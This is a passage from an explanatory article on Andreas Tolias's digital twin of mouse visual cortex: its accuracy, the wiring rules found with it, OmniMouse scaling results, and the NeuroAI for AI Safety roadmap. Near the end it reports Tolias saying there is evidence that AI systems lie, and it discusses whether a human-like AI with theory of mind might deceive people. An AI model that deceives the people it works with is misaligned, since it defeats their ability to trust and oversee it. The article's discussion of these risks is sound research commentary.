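| Median score for the MICrONS mouse on new natural clips, by session | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

The shared core did better on every type of stimulus. It also reproduced a standard laboratory measurement, the orientation each neuron prefers. For the neurons with a strong preference, about 11 per cent of the sample, the model's estimate differed from the angle measured in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43 per cent of neurons, the difference was 7 degrees.

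These are good results for single neurons in an awake animal, but "digital twin" can suggest a closer copy than this model is. A normalised correlation of 0.65 means the model accounts for roughly 42 per cent (0.65 squared) of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses. The new stimuli were also all images shown on the same kind of screen to a mouse whose head could not move. Wang and colleagues call the model "just the beginning" because it covers only parts of the visual system during passive viewing.

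### Cell type and location

For the MICrONS mouse, the team could compare the model with the anatomy. They treated a neuron's 512 weights as a "functional barcode" and trained a simple classifier to guess from it which visual area the neuron was in. The classifier was right 68 per cent of the time, where chance was 25 per cent. For 11 types of excitatory cell, which anatomists had defined by shape, it was right 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance. (Both figures are averages across the categories, so common ones do not dominate.)

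Cell types lie at different depths, and deeper neurons give noisier recordings, so the classifier could have been relying on depth alone. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared a classifier that had only depth with one that had both depth and barcode, and found that adding the barcode improved the predictions.

Bai describes the twin as able to predict the location and cell type of thousands of neurons. Its predictions beat chance, but about two-thirds of those for cell type were wrong, so the barcode would not replace looking at the cell. The result is still interesting because the network contained some anatomical information even though nobody had given it any data on cell shape.

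### Which neurons connect

Physiologists already knew that neurons in V1 with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, a pattern called "like-to-like". Most of the evidence came from small volumes, usually within one layer of V1. It was also hard to tell whether similar neurons actively formed synapses with each other or simply had axons and dendrites in the same places.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They took 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them. For each sending neuron, they compared the receiving neurons with two other groups. The "near misses" had dendrites that came within 5 micrometres of the sending neuron's axon but formed no synapse with it. The second group was neurons in the same region whose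 dendrites never came that close.

To measure similarity, the team showed the digital twin 250 new ten-second clips and correlated the neurons' predicted responses. A real mouse could not have watched that many clips often enough to give reliable averages. Connected neurons responded more similarly than near misses did, and near misses responded more similarly than neurons whose branches never met. This held within V1, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them.

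Next they used the model's separation of "what" from "where". They compared two neurons' feature preferences by the angle between their lists of weights:

similarity = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

They measured similarity in location by the distance between the neurons' positions in the visual field. A neuron's axon ran further alongside the dendrites of neurons with similar feature preferences or nearby positions in the visual field. Once the axon was close to a dendrite, however, only similar feature preferences made a synapse more likely. For some connections involving V1, having nearby positions was associated with fewer synapses.

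Tolias told Bai that it was like choosing friends "based on what they like and not where they are". The comparison leaves out the first half of the finding, that location helps determine which neurons come close enough to connect.

The rule is also a weak tendency. Within V1, an axon formed about one synapse per 0.9 millimetres it ran beside another neuron's dendrites, and an average pair ran together for only 0.009 millimetres. Most neurons with similar preferences therefore do not connect, even when they reach the same patch of tissue. More similar pairs also had larger synapses, but Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032, which would explain about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size.

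The wiring also comes from only one mouse, and the analysis covers only excitatory neurons that responded well to video and that the twin predicted well. Undetected synapses would place some connected pairs among the near misses, which probably makes the measured effect too small. The software may also miss small synapses more often than large ones. Measuring responses with a model is also risky, so the team repeated the main analysis with the mouse's recorded responses and again found that like connects to like. The split between features and location still depends on the network's design, although the result held when the team estimated location in another way.

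In three of the four kinds of connection, neurons that received signals from the same cell resembled each other more than the pairwise rule predicted. Ding and colleagues then trained an ordinary artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it also showed both the pairwise rule and this additional similarity. Removing its like-to-like connections reduced its accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength.

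This supports the idea that the wiring is useful for vision. It is less encouraging for IARPA's original purpose, because a standard network developed the pattern without mouse data, so engineers may have little to gain from copying it.

### Prediction and understanding

The wiring study used the twin to find a rule simple enough to state in a sentence, but Ding and colleagues still described the network itself as "a black box". Neuroscientists disagree about how much such a model can explain.

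In an October 2024 episode of the podcast *Brain Inspired* (Middlebrooks, 2024, *Kenneth Harris and Andreas Tolias explain how artificial intelligence has informed their neuroscience research*), Tolias said he would start with the model that predicts best, even if nobody understands it. Researchers could then run any experiment they like on the model, look for a principle, and test it in the animal. The last step would be to build a simpler model on that principle.

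His example was how a V1 neuron's response to an image in its receptive field changes with what surrounds the image. His group used a network to generate the most effective surroundings and found a different relationship between centre and surround from the one found in earlier experiments with simple patterns. Inception loops confirmed the new finding in mice. The response was stronger when the surroundings continued the central pattern and weaker when they broke it. The group then built a model based on the statistics of natural scenes, which produced the same kind of effect. Tolias conceded that this describes what the neurons do but doesn't identify the circuit responsible.

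Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, prefers to start with methods he already understands. One of these measures how similarly a population of neurons responds to each pair of stimuli, and mathematicians have worked out the implications of such measures in detail. He said of a deep network, "I don't really understand how it works." Tolias replied that researchers can use each approach to check the other. If an understandable model explains only half of what a deep network does, they know how much they are missing.

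Harris was not sure that a simple theory of the brain exists. Astronomers before Kepler could not have guessed that a few laws would account for all their observations, but biologists who sequenced the genome found some 20,000 different genes.

Later in the conversation, Harris said that showing a network is a good model of the brain would take more than matching the brain's responses. Experimenters would also have to disturb the activity of part of the network and the corresponding part of the brain, and show that the effects spread in the same way. He thought this was possible but said nobody had done it.

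Wang and colleagues' twin could not pass such a test as it stands. It calculates each neuron's response from the shared core, not from the other neurons, so switching off one modelled neuron would leave the rest unchanged. Inception loops do not provide this test either, because they change the image rather than the neurons. The twin is better evidence about what neurons respond to than about how they produce those responses. Tolias warned in the podcast against building a model that works well and then moving on.

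Other researchers have begun to study how these models work internally. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the units of a leading model as a physiologist would examine neurons, by recording their responses to simple stimuli. The model's processing stages represented those stimuli in markedly different ways. Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University considered such models more broadly in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025). According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), they expect the training methods behind language models to transform neuroscience, but scientists first need to better understand how the resulting models work.

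*Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, suggests that one core can serve many animals because patterns of activity across large groups of neurons are often similar between individuals. The essay also raises the possibility that the models will be like the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which was as large as the empire it showed and therefore useless. Even then, they might help doctors work out which neurons to stimulate to treat a disease.

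In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, who wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) with Tolias and others, debated AI brain models in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. By then, several teams were spending tens of millions of dollars in the expectation that brain models would keep improving with more data.

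The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues for including the body because a brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles. An animal's movements also determine what it senses next. In the MICrONS experiments, the mouse could run on a treadmill, but running did not change the film. The small loss of accuracy when Wang and colleagues removed running and pupil size from their model is therefore weak evidence of how much the body matters to a mouse that is free to move.

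## Stanford, the Enigma Project and the case for AI safety

### The move to Stanford

In April 2024, a year before the main MICrONS papers came out, Tolias became a professor of ophthalmology at Stanford's Byers Eye Institute. He also has a secondary (courtesy) appointment in electrical engineering. Most of his laboratory staff moved with him from Houston, including Paul Fahey, who had worked with him since 2014 and was a lead author of both 2025 studies of the digital twin.

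The choice of an eye institute reflects Tolias's hope that the work will lead to prosthetic devices that restore sight to blind people. In *Inception insights*, a Stanford Medicine profile about the move, he also said he wanted to build AI that is "more human aligned". In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, but Tolias seems to have meant AI that processes information more as people do, since he expected it to be "more robust and more intelligent".

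### The Enigma Project

The Enigma Project extends the approach of the 2025 foundation model. It aims to build a single model of the mouse and primate brain that combines neural activity, video and behaviour. According to Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, a feature on users of the university's Marlowe supercomputer, the team wants the model to be both a research tool for neuroscientists and a source of designs for more efficient computer vision. The Simons Foundation describes Tolias as a co-founding director of the project.

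Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brain models improve in the same way. Konstantin Willeke leads the AI team in Tolias's laboratory, and Tolias shared the senior authorship with two long-standing collaborators, Fabian Sinz and Alexander Ecker, who now work in Göttingen. The James Fickel Enigma Project Fund supported the study, as did IARPA and other public agencies.

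The earlier twin predicted each neuron's activity from the video and the animal's state. OmniMouse can also use the activity of other neurons, and it can estimate the mouse's behaviour from its neural activity. The team trained it by hiding part of each recording and having the network fill in the gap. They used 119 combinations of this kind, sometimes giving the network only the video, sometimes only the preceding activity, and sometimes the activity of some neurons but not others. Whenever the task was to predict neural activity, the target was one second of activity in 3,072 randomly chosen neurons.

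The data covered 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, recorded in 323 sessions. Willeke and colleagues varied the number of sessions and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). The scores below are correlations between predicted and recorded values.

| Sessions used in training | Parameters | Neurons, from past activity | Neurons, from past activity and video | Behaviour, from neural activity |
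|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 million | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 323 | 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 323 | 20 million | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 323 | 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 323 | 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

(The scores for neurons look low next to those of the 2025 model partly because they make no allowance for the neurons' own variability.)

More data helped on every task, but enlarging the network beyond 80 million parameters made almost no difference. Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are short of data, even for a fairly simple system like the mouse visual cortex. They suggest that richer recordings might produce sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models. So far this is only an analogy. The improvements they measured were gradual, and they call the gains from larger datasets modest.

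Stanford has reported much larger models than these. *The Enigma Project* describes models of about 1 billion parameters trained on up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips, while the *Spotlight* feature mentions several billion parameters and 128 chips. If the OmniMouse result holds, the extra size will help little unless the recordings also become more numerous or more varied. The feature also mentions recordings from more than 300 mice, but this may be a count of sessions, since OmniMouse used 323 sessions from 73 mice.

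Because OmniMouse takes in the activity of other neurons, researchers could change one neuron's activity in the input and see how the predictions for the rest change. That comes closer to the test Kenneth Harris proposed for a good brain model. But the model learned from recordings in which nobody had disturbed the neurons. Two neurons may be active together because a third drives both, so the model could wrongly predict what happens to one when an experimenter switches off the other.

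All the OmniMouse data came from mice. Tolias has said that he expects digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain" eventually (Stanford Medicine, 2025).

### A roadmap for AI safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap for neuroscientists and research funders, gives the fullest account of how such models might make AI safer. Patrick Mineault, then at the Amaranth Foundation, led the work. Tolias was one of 14 authors on the first version, in November 2024, and one of 15 on the April 2025 revision, so its arguments are not necessarily his own.

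Mineault and colleagues use a division of AI safety that DeepMind introduced in 2018:

- **Robustness** means coping safely with unexpected inputs, including ones that an attacker has designed.
- **Specification** means getting a system to do what people intend, even when their instructions are ambiguous or incomplete.
- **Assurance** means being able to check that a system is working as intended.

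The first version had seven proposals. The revision added an eighth, the evolutionary curriculum.

| Proposal | Idea | Aspect of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Build digital twins of sensory systems, find out what makes them robust and use it in AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, then give it a simulated body in a virtual world | Simulation |
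| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the activity of its neurons | Simulation |
| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing models of human thought that reason with probabilities | Simulation, assurance |
| Tuning on brain data | Adjust AI systems so that they represent the world more as brains do | Specification, robustness |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on evolution so that it acquires guardrails | Specification |
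| The brain's loss functions | Work out which goals and rewards shape learning in the brain | Specification |
| Interpretability | Use the methods of neuroscience to study the inner workings of AI | Assurance |

"Simulation" refers to copying a mind as a whole, in the hope that its safe qualities come with it.

### Digital twins of the senses

The proposal closest to Tolias's work concerns adversarial robustness, which engineers have improved but not perfected. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and a similar set of small images took about as much computing power to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people.

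Using a brain as a guide requires an accurate model of it. Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies of visual cortex to estimate how much recording this would take. If F is the share of a neuron's predictable variation that a model accounts for, and t is the recording time, the results followed the curve

F = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a log t + c)))

where a and c are constants fitted to each brain area. The curve rises slowly, then faster, and flattens as it approaches 1. To reach 80 per cent, they estimated 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. That level corresponds to a normalised correlation of roughly 0.89, well above the 0.65 that the 2025 twin reached with less than half an hour of video.

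These figures are optimistic because they come mostly from photographs similar to those used in training. The studies also used different methods, and the estimates cover only the fitting of individual neurons. In the one data set that allowed a comparison, the shared core improved much more slowly with extra data than the part specific to each neuron. Laboratories can pool recordings from many animals to train the core, and Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that sessions of two to three hours would then be enough for mice and macaques. They consider digital twins of humans more speculative, because researchers rarely record single neurons in the human visual cortex.

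Even an accurate twin would still have to make AI more robust. Training classifiers on neural data had improved their robustness in the 2019 mouse experiment and the 2021 monkey experiment, and the roadmap cites two more such studies. In one, a network trained to resemble 188 neurons from a late stage of the macaque visual system gained about 10 to 21 percentage points of accuracy on misleading images.

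Mineault and colleagues then ran a simulation in which an artificial network stood in for the brain. They made this "teacher" robust by training it on misleading examples, then used it to train "student" networks on simple one-dimensional patterns. Some students learned only the teacher's answers. Others also learned to match its internal activity, as a classifier trained on brain data would. With the smallest training set and a strong attack, students trained on answers alone were right 45 per cent of the time, while those that also matched the teacher's activity were right 62 per cent of the time. But training students directly on misleading examples gave 68 per cent, and combining the two methods added at most one percentage point.

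This was a favourable test for brain data, because the teacher was known to be robust and could supply unlimited examples without noise. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and finally disappeared. Digital twins could reduce this noise, as in the 2019 mouse experiment. Even so, Mineault and colleagues call the direct path from neural data to robustness "rather narrow". They place more hope in finding out how the brain achieves robustness and using that to design new methods. They also recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, since most existing data come from ordinary ones.

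The same experiments are relevant to the proposal to tune AI on brain data. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers, however it reaches them, while brain data could also guide the intermediate steps. Proponents hope that AI would then generalise more like people and learn new concepts from fewer examples.

### Embodied digital twins

A sensory twin predicts how neurons respond to what an animal sees. An embodied twin would also have to predict what the animal does next and how its movements change what it senses. To build one, researchers would train a network to predict future brain activity from past activity, connect it to a simulated body, and train it further in a virtual world. Parts of this already exist. One group trained a network to control a virtual rat so that it imitated the movements of real rats, and the network's internal activity resembled activity recorded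 from the real rats' movement circuits.

The safety argument comes from older proposals to simulate a human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people would find such a simulation easier to understand than other advanced AI, that it would inherit human values, and that the enormous investment it required would give society more warning. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three arguments. People may not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs, the human motives it would inherit include aggression and the desire for power, and a crude simulation might help its makers build the next one sooner than expected. They respond that a simulation only needs to be safer than the other routes to advanced AI.

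Data are a bigger problem for embodied twins than for sensory twins. Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of freely available brain recordings, most of them not of single neurons. Single-neuron recordings from animals came to about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour), and ten datasets held more than 94 per cent of them. The OmniMouse dataset contains 150 billion measurements, taken 6 to 14 times a second, which works out at roughly 3 to 7 million neuron-hours. One collaboration has therefore gathered about as much single-neuron data as the public archives held, or more. But the recordings come from one part of the brain, in mice that could run on a wheel and had no task to perform, so they contain little of the behaviour an embodied twin would need.

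### What Tolias has said about AI risk

On Middlebrooks's podcast in October 2024, Tolias compared AI to the first steam engines, which people built before they understood thermodynamics and which "used to blow up all the time". The engines became safer after scientists began to measure temperature and pressure and worked out the laws behind them. He thought AI might be going through a similar phase, and saw "some danger" in building complex systems that nobody understands.

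He was unsure how far AI would go. He thought each new version of ChatGPT was an incremental improvement and that the big companies were running out of training data. He also did not expect autonomous AI scientists soon. But he thought "a new revolution" was possible, and said that some days he woke up feeling it had arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than his more sceptical remarks suggested, and it now does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

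He sounded more worried in an Allen Institute podcast released after the MICrONS results came out in April 2025. He described AI as "brute force engineering" by companies in a race, without a good scientific theory of intelligence. He said people had perhaps already built something superintelligent but did not understand how it worked, and that there was evidence that such systems lie. He also said people in AI worried more about safety than about consciousness.

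As a scientific remedy, he proposed comparing a digital twin of a brain with an artificial network to look for principles that apply to both. He did not discuss regulation or a pause in AI development in that interview. He hoped for more powerful AI as well as safer AI, suggesting that combining neural recordings with behaviour could become "a nuclear fuel for AI".

### Objections and replies

Tolias's models come mainly from the visual cortex, which may reveal little about values. A robot could recognise every object correctly, even under adversarial attack, and still pursue a harmful goal. Mineault and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that an AI that could predict how people perceive a situation should misread their instructions less often, because those instructions assume a human view of the world. They turn to other proposals for the goals themselves, especially the study of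 the brain's loss functions, which would require experiments on motivation and choice. The behaviour in the OmniMouse data, by contrast, consists of running, eye position and pupil size.

Brains are also hard to interpret, so copying one into a network could produce another system that nobody understands. A network is much easier to study than a brain because researchers can inspect and change every unit, but this does not guarantee an explanation. Willeke and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting large networks among the limitations of OmniMouse. The proposal to use neuroscience methods directly on AI systems avoids this problem because it does not depend on a good model of a brain.

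People deceive each other, so a more human-like AI might do the same. Mineault and colleagues accept that a simple copy of a human brain would include its faults, and that copying an especially admirable person would not solve this. They propose copying only selected abilities, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want). It may be possible to copy perception on its own. Theory of mind is a harder case because people need it to deceive others as well as to help them, so an AI with that ability would still need a reason to use it for good.

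Better brain models could also make AI more capable without making it safer. The roadmap gives priority to methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but the two are hard to separate in Tolias's programme, because he wants AI that is more intelligent as well as more robust, and Enigma's aims include better computer vision. Companies including Meta and Neuralink also released or began building brain foundation models in 2026, according to The Transmitter. Brain data have not yet beaten standard engineering methods for making networks robust, so the results so far give little cause for alarm, but also little evidence of a large benefit to safety.

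The most pressing difficulty is time. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If those trends continue, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes and 10 million with imaging would be common by 2035. They do not expect recordings of every neuron in a mammal's brain in time to help with AI safety. They hope a sample will be enough, because the activity of many neurons follows shared patterns. They also hope more investment will speed up the technology.

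AI itself might help neuroscience keep up. Tolias said in the Allen Institute podcast that people and AI would work together to understand the brain. Faster analysis would be useful, but OmniMouse suggests that the field mainly lacks recordings, which still require experiments with living animals.
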